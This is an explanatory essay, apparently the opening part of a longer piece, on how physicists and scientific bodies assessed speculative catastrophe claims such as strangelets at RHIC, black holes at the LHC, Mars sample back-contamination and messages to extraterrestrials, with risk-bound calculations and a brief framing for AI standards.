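# How scientific bodies have judged speculative catastrophe claims, from particle colliders to Mars samples, and what carries over to AI

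## What a speculative catastrophe claim is and the four main cases

A speculative catastrophe claim is a claim that an activity could cause very large harm by a mechanism that someone has described but nobody has observed. Scientific institutions have had to judge several. The earliest seems to date from the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos worked out whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere alight (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). The main later cases concern two particle colliders, the return of rock samples from Mars, and radio messages to possible civilisations around other stars.

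Air crashes are a different sort of danger, because planes do crash and investigators usually find out why. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, and estimates about one serious accident per ten million flights. The inputs are crude, and they actually give something nearer one in twelve million, but better counts would improve the estimate. Nobody can use this method for a machine that might destroy the planet, because no such disaster has happened and nobody would survive one to count it.

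Some dangers fall in between. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but they had few cold launches to count. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Price takes this as a sign that counted probabilities and expert judgement differ in degree. That seems right, although the thousandfold disagreement also suggests that expert judgement may be very imprecise when there are few cases to count.

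Other claims have no mechanism at all. An example is the claim that something terrible might follow because a new machine is more powerful than anything before it. Such a claim could be true, but it contains nothing to check. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, describes two ways of answering a fear that does come with a mechanism. Closer analysis may show that the mechanism contradicts well-established physics, or the mechanism, if real, would have left traces that we should have seen by now. Both answers require a definite mechanism. A definite claim can also become impossible to check if its defenders change its assumptions whenever evidence counts against it. The physicists who reviewed the first of the two colliders complained, "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

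People who write AI standards (written requirements that AI developers must meet or are expected to meet) look at these cases because some of the harms they must consider are also unprecedented, though someone has described how they could happen. Price complained in 2023 that AI, unlike spaceflight, did not yet have institutions with the authority to judge such warnings.

### The four cases

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei. The chief fear was that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical small lump of matter containing many strange quarks (heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms). A strangelet might convert the matter around it into more of the same until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, appointed four particle physicists to examine this and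 other fears (*Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, Physics Today, 2000). They saw no reason to delay the collider (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, 1999).

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that it would make microscopic black holes, which would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, and their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found no basis for any conceivable threat. CERN's governing council then asked for a second opinion, and the Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed that finding.

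The Mars case is about back-contamination, the release of extraterrestrial organisms or other harmful biological material into Earth's environment. Any Martian microbes that survived the journey in a sample tube might infect people or damage ecosystems. In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged that the potential for large-scale harm "appears to be low, but is not demonstrably zero", and recommended that NASA treat every sample as potentially hazardous until tests prove otherwise. No spacecraft has yet brought a sample back from Mars. China plans to launch a mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031, while NASA, which dropped its earlier plan over cost, will start looking for a new one in January 2027 (Smith, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, 2026). The Chinese samples will go to a containment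 laboratory in Hefei (Xinhua, *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission*, 2026).

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to possible alien civilisations, as astronomers did in 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. The fear is that a hostile, more advanced civilisation could detect a signal and learn where we are. No one has issued a ruling that binds senders. The International Academy of Astronautics has published voluntary principles for scientists who search for signals, but anyone with a strong enough transmitter is still free to send a message.

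The four cases are speculative in different ways. In the collider case, the dangerous object is hypothetical, and so is most of what it would do. In the Mars case, only the organism is hypothetical; biologists know a good deal about how infections and invasive species spread. The risk from METI depends on the intentions of beings nobody has met, and nobody can work those out from physics or biology. Physicists can therefore calculate things about a strangelet that nobody can calculate about an alien government, and any comparison of the verdicts has to allow for that difference.

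### Cosmic rays, collision energy and energy density

Much of the evidence about collider safety comes from cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the LHC dispute, explains that these are particles that magnetic fields across the galaxy accelerate to very high speeds. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and every other body in space for billions of years, and the most energetic have far more energy than particles in any collider. This is the basis of the natural-experiment argument, the inference that an activity is safe because nature has done the same thing many times without disaster. The argument is appealing partly because it does not depend much on the specific danger. If a certain kind of collision could make something lethal, known or unknown, then nature's collisions should have made it too.

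Physicists measure the energy of particles in electronvolts (eV). The LHC is designed to give each proton 7 trillion electronvolts (7 TeV), so two protons collide with 14 TeV, which Ellis and colleagues liken to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. When equal particles meet head-on, all of that energy can go into making new particles. When a fast particle hits one at rest, most of the energy carries the debris forward, much as a lorry that hits a parked car pushes the wreck down the road. Collision energy here means only the energy left over for making new particles. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a particle at rest therefore needs about 100,000 TeV to match a 14 TeV collision at the LHC.

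Plenty of them have it, and the most energetic cosmic rays on record carry about a thousand times more. Ellis and colleagues calculate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the matching energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors should see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life. On these figures nature has already run the whole LHC programme on Earth about a hundred thousand times. (A public summary, CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, puts it at about a million.)

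Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect match for collider collisions. Anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Earth keeps moving fast, while a collider can make things that barely move. A slow black hole might stay inside the planet instead of passing straight through as a fast one would. Physicists had to use further arguments to account for this difference.

Total energy is a poor guide to danger. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that if it were a good one, hitting a major-league fastball would be a far more dangerous experiment than any done at an accelerator laboratory. A fastball carries about 130 joules, roughly twenty million times the energy of two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC, which is about 40 TeV. But the ball's energy is spread across nearly 10²⁶ protons and neutrons, so each has only about a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt, compared with 100 billion electronvolts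 for each proton or neutron in a gold nucleus at RHIC.

Energy has to be packed into a very small volume to set off anything new, so energy density matters more than total energy. The panel preferred to measure the energy at which the smallest constituents of the nuclei, mainly quarks and the gluons that bind them, collide. By that measure, the Tevatron near Chicago and an earlier collider at CERN had already gone higher than RHIC. A gold collision at RHIC has nearly three times the total energy of a proton collision at the LHC, but the LHC went much further into unexplored energies because its 14 TeV are shared between two protons, while RHIC's 40 TeV are spread across 394 protons and neutrons.

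But the panel acknowledged that colliders like RHIC were new in the size of the region that reached high density and in the number of quarks it contained, several hundred at once. Energy density alone therefore does not settle everything. These differences matter more for strangelets than for black holes, and the panel gave strangelets most of its attention.

### Risk bounds, risk estimates and expected deaths

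A long run of harmless natural collisions gives a risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of disaster. If nature has done something a million times without disaster, the chance of disaster the next time is unlikely to be more than a few in a million. The true chance could be one in a trillion or zero, and the record is consistent with either. A risk estimate, by contrast, is a best guess at the probability itself, like Price's figure for air accidents.

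The two are easy to confuse, especially when each is given as a single small number. Kent proposes that anyone who offers a bound as reassurance should assume the true probability equals that bound, then ask whether they would still go ahead. If they would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, although it may still form part of a good case alongside other arguments.

The size of the harm has to come in somewhere, and the simplest way to bring it in is through expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Three physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, had calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over its ten years of operation was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. The world then had about six billion people, so Kent's sum runs:

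2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The bound guarantees only that expected deaths are at most 120. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have got political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The objection has some force against reading 120 as a forecast, because the figure is an upper limit calculated from another upper limit, and Kent himself says the risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct. But Kent uses the calculation to ask whether this bound would be enough if we had no other evidence, and the objection is much weaker against that use.

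### Six steps for comparing the cases

The same six steps come up in nearly every case, roughly in this order.

1. The trigger is whatever turns a worry into something an institution has to answer. Triage belongs here: deciding which claims get a full review, which get a short answer and which get none. When people feared a runaway fusion reaction in a nitrogen tank in the LHC's tunnel, CERN needed only a few lines to reply, mainly to point out that the tunnel has no nitrogen tanks.

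2. Evidence covers what the reviewers accept and how strong it has to be before they call an activity safe (the evidentiary standard). The collider panels leaned on cosmic rays. The National Research Council had a natural experiment of its own to hand, the Martian meteorites that regularly land on Earth, and did not rely on it, because nobody knows whether a microbe could survive the trip.

3. The allowance for error is the room a body leaves for argument error, the possibility that a safety argument fails through a wrong theory, a wrong model or a wrong calculation. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw may well be much greater than one in a billion, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out.

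4. The acceptance threshold is the probability of harm below which a body lets an activity go ahead. The RHIC panel expressly declined to name one. European rules for Mars samples do contain a number, a chance of at most one in a million that a single unsterilised particle gets out, which Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, reports that a recent review upheld.

5. The reviewers matter for what they know, for who picked them and for what they stood to lose. The head of the laboratory chose the RHIC panel, and four of the five authors of the LHC report worked in CERN's own theory division.

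6. The aftermath is what happened to the verdict later, and whether anyone went on checking it. By 2008 RHIC had run for eight years and its detectors had found no strangelets. METI may never get a test of that kind within a human lifetime: an answer to a message sent to a star a hundred light-years away could not arrive for two centuries.

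## How a worry becomes a formal review

What triggers a review strongly affects when it happens and what questions the reviewers have to answer. The letters page of a magazine triggered the review at RHIC.

*Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC in March 1999 and printed readers' reactions in its July issue. Gordon Smith's *Re: Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a post to a physics mailing list, reproduces them. Michael Cogill, a reader in British Columbia, worried that recreating a kind of matter from the early universe might "alter the underlying nature of things such that it cannot be restored". Another reader, Walter Wagner, asked about miniature black holes. He had calculated that RHIC had too little energy to make one, but he might have been wrong, and he asked whether the machine was "for certain below the threshold".

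The magazine had asked Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to reply. He dismissed the black holes and then brought up something neither letter had mentioned. There was, he wrote, "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets. He thought a disaster implausible here too, because strangelets, if they existed at all, would start out very small and were "not aggressive". So the fear that came to dominate the affair came from a physicist who was trying to calm people down. (Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, attributes it to Wagner, but Wagner's letter is only about black holes.)

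On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London published a story headlined "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". An editorial in the same issue accused scientists of acting first and asking questions later, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999). Brookhaven received phone calls around the clock.

Accounts differ on whether the newspapers caused the review. Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets*, a short article for *Scientific American*, that the committee came after the press stories. According to *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), a Brookhaven National Laboratory staff newsletter, the director, Marburger, was already organising the committee because of the letters. The laboratory's version is probably right, since the *Sunday Times* story mentioned the committee.

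Marburger wanted a panel of outside physicists to gather the known arguments for safety in one document. Park (1999), in *What's New for Jul 23, 1999*, a newsletter for the American Physical Society, objected to the newspaper's claim that the panel would investigate the danger, because Marburger had asked the panel to explain why there was nothing to worry about. Marburger had already announced on 19 July that there was "no chance" of disaster. On 12 August the US Department of Energy approved the start of operations on the grounds that RHIC had met its cost and schedule targets and its environmental, safety and health requirements. The panel's report is dated 28 September, nearly seven weeks later.

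The official approval therefore did not depend on the committee's answer. Still, the laboratory expected the report well before RHIC reached the energies that any of the scenarios required, so a warning could have come in time. The members collected old arguments and also made new calculations where they thought these necessary. But people who are asked to explain why something is safe are less likely to report that it isn't.

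The public also tends to worry about whichever machine is in the news. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that people could have raised the strangelet worry before earlier experiments with heavy nuclei at Brookhaven and CERN. They thought the danger was greater in those experiments, which ran at lower energies than RHIC, though it was still immeasurably small. Yet they knew of no earlier detailed study of the catastrophe a strangelet might cause.

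Another fear about RHIC was examined much earlier. Some physicists had speculated that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into another one, destroying everything. Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined this in 1983, prompted by the proposal to build RHIC rather than by a newspaper story. That was sixteen years before the machine was ready, whereas the other scenario got a serious analysis only in the last few months. The difference in timing seems to have depended mostly on who happened to take an interest.

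Press attention also fades. *The Black Hole Case* recounts that when Kent later found mistakes in the RHIC safety work, the newspapers did not return to the subject.

### Reviews ordered by the operator

CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up a safety group to head off a similar reaction to the LHC, according to Cartlidge. Ellis and colleagues likewise write that management wanted a report "in advance of similar questions about the LHC". The group produced a fourteen-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). The title refers only to collisions of heavy nuclei, the kind that had raised concern at RHIC, but the group also considered black holes.

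The RHIC panel had thought that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's account of the dispute, the 2003 group concluded that any such black holes would evaporate at once. A well-regarded physicist questioned the theory of evaporation in 2004, and CERN commissioned more work. A second safety group, set up in 2007, reported in 2008.

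An operator who expects questions can start a review earlier than one who is already answering them. CERN had its first report five years before the LHC started, but CERN (2008) dates the project from 1994, so that report came nine years in. The second reached CERN's council in June 2008, when the machine was nearly finished, and appeared in a journal on 5 September, days before the first beam. Kent would rather have independent experts assess an experiment before anyone builds it. That seems sensible, because by 2008 a finding of danger would have meant writing off billions of euros, and few people would have wanted to look for one.

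John Ellis, a CERN theorist on the 2008 group, told Cartlidge that there was "no scientific motivation for these reviews" and called them "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the same cosmic-ray argument rebuts each new scenario, and he accepted that CERN owed people a demonstration. His remark probably understates the value of the reviews. The 2003 group conceded that the LHC might make black holes, and the later work answered an objection that the first report had not dealt with. But his remark suggests that at least one reviewer saw the job as showing that the LHC was safe, rather than finding out whether it was.

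CERN was preparing for the public's questions, which came largely from the previous controversy. This approach can easily miss a danger that nobody is expected to ask about.

### A rule that needs no alarm

Mars samples are different because the duty to consider the danger existed long before anyone could collect one. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states exploring space to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to take appropriate measures where necessary. Article VI also makes states responsible for private missions, which they must authorise and supervise.

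The treaty does not define what is appropriate. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a policy to help states comply, though COSPAR (2026) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. The policy sorts missions into five categories by where they go and what they do there. Category V covers everything that comes back to Earth. According to a summary by COSPAR (2025), a mission gets "unrestricted" return if scientific opinion holds that its target has no native life, as with the moons of Mars. All other return missions fall under "restricted Earth return".

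This rule applies whenever a mission brings material back from a place that might have life, even if nobody has written to a magazine or described a particular microbe and how it would spread. The sample stays restricted unless there are good grounds for thinking the place lifeless. At the colliders, by contrast, physicists went ahead by default and assessed specific mechanisms for catastrophe when someone proposed them.

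A standing rule can still have gaps on questions its drafters have not settled. Until the 2026 edition, the policy had no guidance on returning samples from icy worlds, including Europa and Enceladus, two moons with liquid oceans beneath their ice. The panel that maintains the policy had held back changes for the outer solar system until it had published science and a full consensus to support them. This approach was reasonable but slow, and it worked because no spacecraft was about to bring back ice. The new edition also exempts missions that are already on their way or in advanced development. Because the policy is voluntary, a state could accept the duty in Article IX but decide that much weaker precautions would satisfy it.

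This sort of rule also depends on knowing in advance which activities to name. "Bringing back material from another world" is easy to recognise. A rule for colliders that might make strangelets would have been much harder to write in 1967, because nobody had yet proposed strangelets.

### No trigger, and a warning from inside

METI has no comparable trigger. People have argued for decades about whether messages to other stars are dangerous, but no institution has to respond to those concerns before a signal is sent. The people most likely to go unheard are those who would share the danger but have no say over the transmitter.

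Scientists working on a technology can also raise the alarm before it exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked on steps towards mirror bacteria, warned in the journal *Science* against creating these organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. They feared that the bacteria could evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and thought the ability to make them was probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that the danger was not real, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the subject.

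The timing was much better than at either collider, since nobody had a finished machine to defend. The evidence was weaker, because there was no organism to test. This route also depends on insiders who see the danger and will argue against work in their own field. At RHIC and the LHC the insiders saw no danger, so waiting for them would have produced no review.

### Which scenarios get a hearing

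Once a review starts, the reviewers have to decide which scenarios to consider. Ellis and colleagues considered the speculative scenarios that had been "discussed in the scientific literature" and raised possible safety issues. The RHIC panel had looked a little more widely, at recent correspondence as well as published papers.

The literature filter is attractive because a scenario that physicists have published usually comes with a mechanism that reviewers can check. But the people who publish a mechanism may never think of it as a danger. Ord and colleagues found no theory paper on black holes at the LHC that treated them as a hazard, mainly because the theorists all assumed that the black holes would evaporate immediately. Two of those theorists had proposed using the LHC to test whether black holes do evaporate, so critics concluded that nobody yet knew. People with a different worry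 put the scenario together from parts that were all in the literature.

CERN's physicists sometimes answered claims that failed the filter. A science blogger, Alan Gillis, suggested that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets might explode like a small supernova. *The Black Hole Case* traces the idea almost entirely to him. Two CERN theorists wrote a paper in reply, explaining that physicists had seen this kind of explosion only in rubidium, which is too different from helium for the comparison to hold. A short answer like this takes little work, and seems better than ignoring a specific claim because it appeared on a blog.

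Some physicists thought these reviews had no natural stopping point. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a particle physicist at Princeton, told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". In quantum theory almost any outcome has some chance above zero, so if that were enough to require a review, even outcomes as absurd as this one would need one.

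Johnson calls this a straw man. Critics argued that current theory gave a specific reason to think CERN's machine might make black holes, and that nobody had a good way to rule out the worst consequences. None of them had asked CERN to stop just because quantum theory allows anything. The dragon argument could also be used to dismiss any warning. Quantum theory allows a chance that a cigarette will turn into a stick of dynamite, but that has no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

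Johnson describes the critics' argument correctly, whether or not they were right that nobody could rule out a disaster. But the dragon example shows that, to earn a hearing, a claim needs some reason to think the activity could cause the harm, not just a lack of proof that the risk is zero.

The pencil objection goes after the warning by Ord and colleagues that a safety argument may have a hidden flaw. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't end the world, so their reasoning might seem to forbid dropping pencils. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. What matters for the decision is the difference between two probabilities:

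P(catastrophe if you drop it) − P(catastrophe if you don't)

The chance that a pencil causes the end of the world and the chance that it prevents it don't have to be exactly zero. But with nothing to connect pencils to the end of the world, there is no reason to think one chance is larger than the other, so the two cancel out.

The possible harms of running the LHC and of not running it do not cancel out, because physicists had described how switching it on might lead to a black hole inside the Earth, and nobody had described an equally definite harm that might follow from leaving it off. Stephen Hawking called the collider "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out", but that is a general hope about curiosity, which a reviewer cannot check. Ord and colleagues also reply that their method could go wrong only if decision theory itself were flawed, which would be very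 big news. This second reply is less convincing, since philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses, but the first does not depend on it.

Both replies rely on a mechanism, which members of the public may not be able to supply. Cogill's letter gave none, and his fear that physicists might alter the underlying nature of things, taken literally, is hardly easier to check than the dragons. Yet it closely resembles the collapse of empty space, which Hut and Rees had analysed in 1983 with a definite mechanism and a calculation. Before rejecting such a letter, a reviewer could at least ask whether someone who knows the field can find a mechanism that fits it.

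## Strangelets at Brookhaven and the evidence from cosmic rays

Ordinary nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, but a negatively charged strangelet would attract them. In the scenario that Jaffe and colleagues examined for RHIC, such a strangelet comes to rest in the material around the collider, pulls in a nucleus and absorbs some of its protons and neutrons, becoming positively charged. It then captures electrons until it is negative again and can absorb another nucleus.

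In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) worked out what would happen if a strangelet kept growing. At about 0.3 nanograms it would be too heavy for solid matter to support and would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the Earth's mass. The RHIC panel thought of several ways the growth might stop early, but did not rely on them because nobody could model them well enough, and argued instead that the process would never start.

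### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

The panel set out four conditions that would all have to hold for a catastrophe: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do damage, gold collisions produce such lumps, and the lumps have a negative charge.

Bulk stability was the hardest to rule out. The physicist Edward Witten had suggested in 1984 that strange matter might have less energy than ordinary nuclear matter and so be more stable. Ordinary nuclei could still survive, because changing one or a few of a nucleus's quarks into strange quarks raises its energy, and changing many at once is extremely improbable. Rough calculations gave stable strange matter only when physicists set one parameter of their model below its usual value, and the panel called stability "unlikely, but not impossible". The searches were more encouraging, because nobody had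 found a stable light strangelet, which would look like an abnormally heavy isotope, such as a nitrogen atom with a mass of 100 instead of 14.

Even if large lumps are stable, small ones probably are not, because strange matter should have a surface tension, which has a greater effect on small lumps. The panel thought that strangelets with fewer than about 10 to 30 baryons (protons, neutrons and similar particles) were unlikely to be stable, and two gold nuclei contain only 394 in total. A dangerous strangelet would have to be at least metastable, which here means lasting 10⁻⁷ seconds or more, long enough to slow down and stop in matter.

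A strangelet's charge depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of all three have no net charge. Strange quarks are heavier and take more energy to make, so strange matter should contain fewer of them and have a slight positive charge. Strong enough forces between the quarks could reverse this, but those forces would also tend to push the strangelet apart. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and stay in the wall of the machine like any other nucleus.

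Madsen (2000) calculated in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged* that strangelets of intermediate size are positive even if strange matter in bulk is negative, because strange quarks are scarce near a strangelet's surface. A growing strangelet would have to pass through those sizes, so it would stop growing there. This is a strong objection to the scenario, though it too depends on a model of matter that nobody has observed.

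The panel put most weight on production. A strangelet is a cold object and a gold collision is at least ten times too hot for it, so they compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. They also had data. At Brookhaven's older accelerator, each extra baryon in a cluster made the cluster about 50 times rarer, and physicists estimated that each strange quark made it about five times rarer again. Collisions produce a two-baryon nucleus about once each. A negative strangelet with 20 baryons needs 18 more, and 22 strange quarks:

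0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC planned about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The panel considered this a generous overestimate because it assumes that a cluster with the right ingredients always rearranges into a strangelet. They also expected clusters to form less easily at higher energies, one reason they thought RHIC safer than earlier machines.

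According to the panel, a disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to all be wrong. The arguments are probably less independent than that. Bulk stability and negative charge both become possible if the same model parameter is unusually low, so one mistake about that parameter would weaken two of the four arguments. The production argument is more independent of the others because it depends mainly on measured collisions.

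### Collisions in the past light cone

The panel also used evidence from cosmic rays, which is strongest against a different feared catastrophe, the collapse of empty space. Such a collapse would spread at the speed of light, so if a collision anywhere in our past light cone (the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now) had started one, it would have reached us already.

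Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, calculated that this region had survived some 10⁵ cosmic-ray collisions with energies of at least 10¹¹ GeV, about seven million times the energy of a proton collision at the LHC. That covered collisions between single particles. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recalls extending the argument to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven later the same year. The RHIC panel updated the heavy-nucleus figure to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. Dividing the planned number of collisions by the natural number gives the bound:

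2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold collision needs two gold nuclei, so the bound weakens by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The panel seems to have left out a factor in its own formula. Including it would weaken the bound another thirtyfold, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

The argument needs few assumptions because the collapse would spread from wherever it began, no matter how fast the debris moved or what it hit afterwards. A separate difficulty is that nobody could be alive to record a collapse that had reached them. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, reached the same verdict partly from theory, finding that a violent collision is hardly more likely to set off a collapse than empty space is to collapse by itself. He also thinks the usual count of natural collisions is probably too low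 by tens of orders of magnitude, because it leaves out the places where cosmic rays originate.

### The survival of the Moon

Strangelets are a harder case, because a strangelet has to stop in matter before it can do harm. The panel looked at the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to protect it. About 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, an iron nucleus from space hits an iron nucleus on the Moon with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator. Over five billion years, that adds up to about 10²⁸ collisions. (Jaffe and colleagues first gave the rate as 2 × 10¹³ a second, which does not fit their total.) If RHIC could be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have had roughly 10¹⁷ of them, and any one that survived would have converted the Moon.

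This comparison assumes that collisions on the Moon are like those at RHIC, but RHIC collides gold with gold, and lunar soil contains too little gold to give a useful bound on such collisions. The panel therefore used iron as the target in every case. For the incoming nucleus it used either iron or "gold", which meant any nucleus with more than 70 protons. Fast cosmic rays are also rarer than slow ones, so the number of iron collisions falls from 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²² at RHIC's energy.

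The speed of the products is the most awkward difference. A strangelet that flew off as fast as most cosmic-ray debris would probably break up against other nuclei in the lunar soil before it stopped. The panel assumed that a few strangelets would come out slowly, among the fragments of the nucleus that had been sitting in the soil. After allowing for losses at RHIC as well, they reduced the lunar count by a factor of a million. For iron at the lower energy this leaves 10²², and the bound is:

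2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

The table gives the bounds for ten years of running. The panel's first version, from September 1999, gave numbers of lunar strangelets instead of bounds, so that column uses Kent's later conversions. For example, if one strangelet at RHIC would imply 10,000 surviving on the Moon, and there were none, then the chance of producing one at RHIC is at most about 1 in 10,000.

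| Lunar collisions taken as a fair copy of RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | Bound, first version (1999) | Bound, revised version (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none | none |

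The bounds get weaker as the lunar collisions get more like RHIC's, and in the closest match there is no bound. The panel trusted the strongest bound because they believed that lower energies were more dangerous and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Both beliefs are plausible, but they come from theory, so the lunar bound is less empirical than it looks.

### Strangelets in stars

Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold even if every strangelet formed at rest relative to the centre of its collision. In that case, strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would be moving too fast to survive, while those made at RHIC might be slow enough. So they considered the rare head-on collisions in space between cosmic rays of nearly equal energy, which resemble collisions in a collider. A slow strangelet made this way would drift until it became part of a new star, then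 destroy the star in something like a supernova.

Let p be the chance that one gold collision makes a slow strangelet. By their calculation, ten billion years of cosmic rays would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the average star would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them. They took a typical galaxy to have 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and at most five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again, or 0.0025 a year. Therefore:

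2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p ÷ 10¹⁰ years < 0.0025 a year, so p < 10⁻¹⁹

Multiplying the bound per collision by 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years at RHIC. If a strangelet consumed a star slowly, the star would shine too brightly instead of exploding, and the bound would be the same. On their most pessimistic assumptions about how fast this happens, the bound is a hundred times weaker.

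They concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out to them that this was a mistake. The bound makes a disaster unlikely early in such a run, but still allows a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth before the run ended.

The same method gives a much weaker result for the LHC, which also collides heavy nuclei for part of each year. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match those collisions are rarer, so the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. Over ten years the bound would be roughly 1 in 1,000. This weaker bound is not evidence that the LHC is more dangerous than RHIC. Still, Dar and colleagues thought it advisable to find a better limit before those experiments began.

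### Kent's loopholes

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against both sets of bounds to test the cosmic-ray arguments. He did not claim that the collider was too dangerous to run.

The panel had written that only a "bizarre" assumption about the strangelets' speed would wipe out the lunar bounds. Kent replied that no assumption about speed was needed. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets in any number, the Moon provides no bound, even if the panel was right about everything else. He also questioned the formula for how many strangelets survive slowing down, and the range of speed distributions the panel had tried.

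He found more gaps in the argument from stars. Dar and colleagues had assumed that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive its collisions with hydrogen in space. Their bound depends on the cube of that speed, so it would be a thousand times weaker if the true limit were a hundredth of the speed of light. A strangelet might also turn into something harmless when it met hydrogen, yet grow when it met the heavier nuclei found on Earth. Or each nucleus it absorbed might speed it up, until it moved fast enough to break up.

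Early decay seems the most serious of these loopholes, because it requires only that strangelets have a limited lifetime. If they lasted between a microsecond and a million years, those made at RHIC could stop in matter and start to grow, while nearly all those made in space would decay before they reached a star. The panel accepted this point in its revised version and thanked Kent and Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* reader, for correspondence about it. The panel still thought the scenario contrived, because it estimated that a strangelet that decayed in this way would rarely last even 10⁻⁷ seconds.

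Early decay does not affect the lunar argument, because a strangelet that stops in lunar soil has as much time to react as one at RHIC. Dangerous strangelets would be consistent with both bounds only if they had a lifetime in the right range and some other property that explained the Moon's survival, such as forming only in collisions between very heavy nuclei. That combination is improbable, but neither group had estimated how improbable, and Kent objected that their bounds meant little without such an estimate.

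Kent also questioned the claim that a positive strangelet poses no threat. Inside the Sun, the pressure would force nuclei together despite their charges, and a positive strangelet could grow there. Something would have to carry it there, perhaps a spacecraft containing recycled detector parts. Kent thought the danger was small but justified some care in handling such material.

### What changed between the two versions

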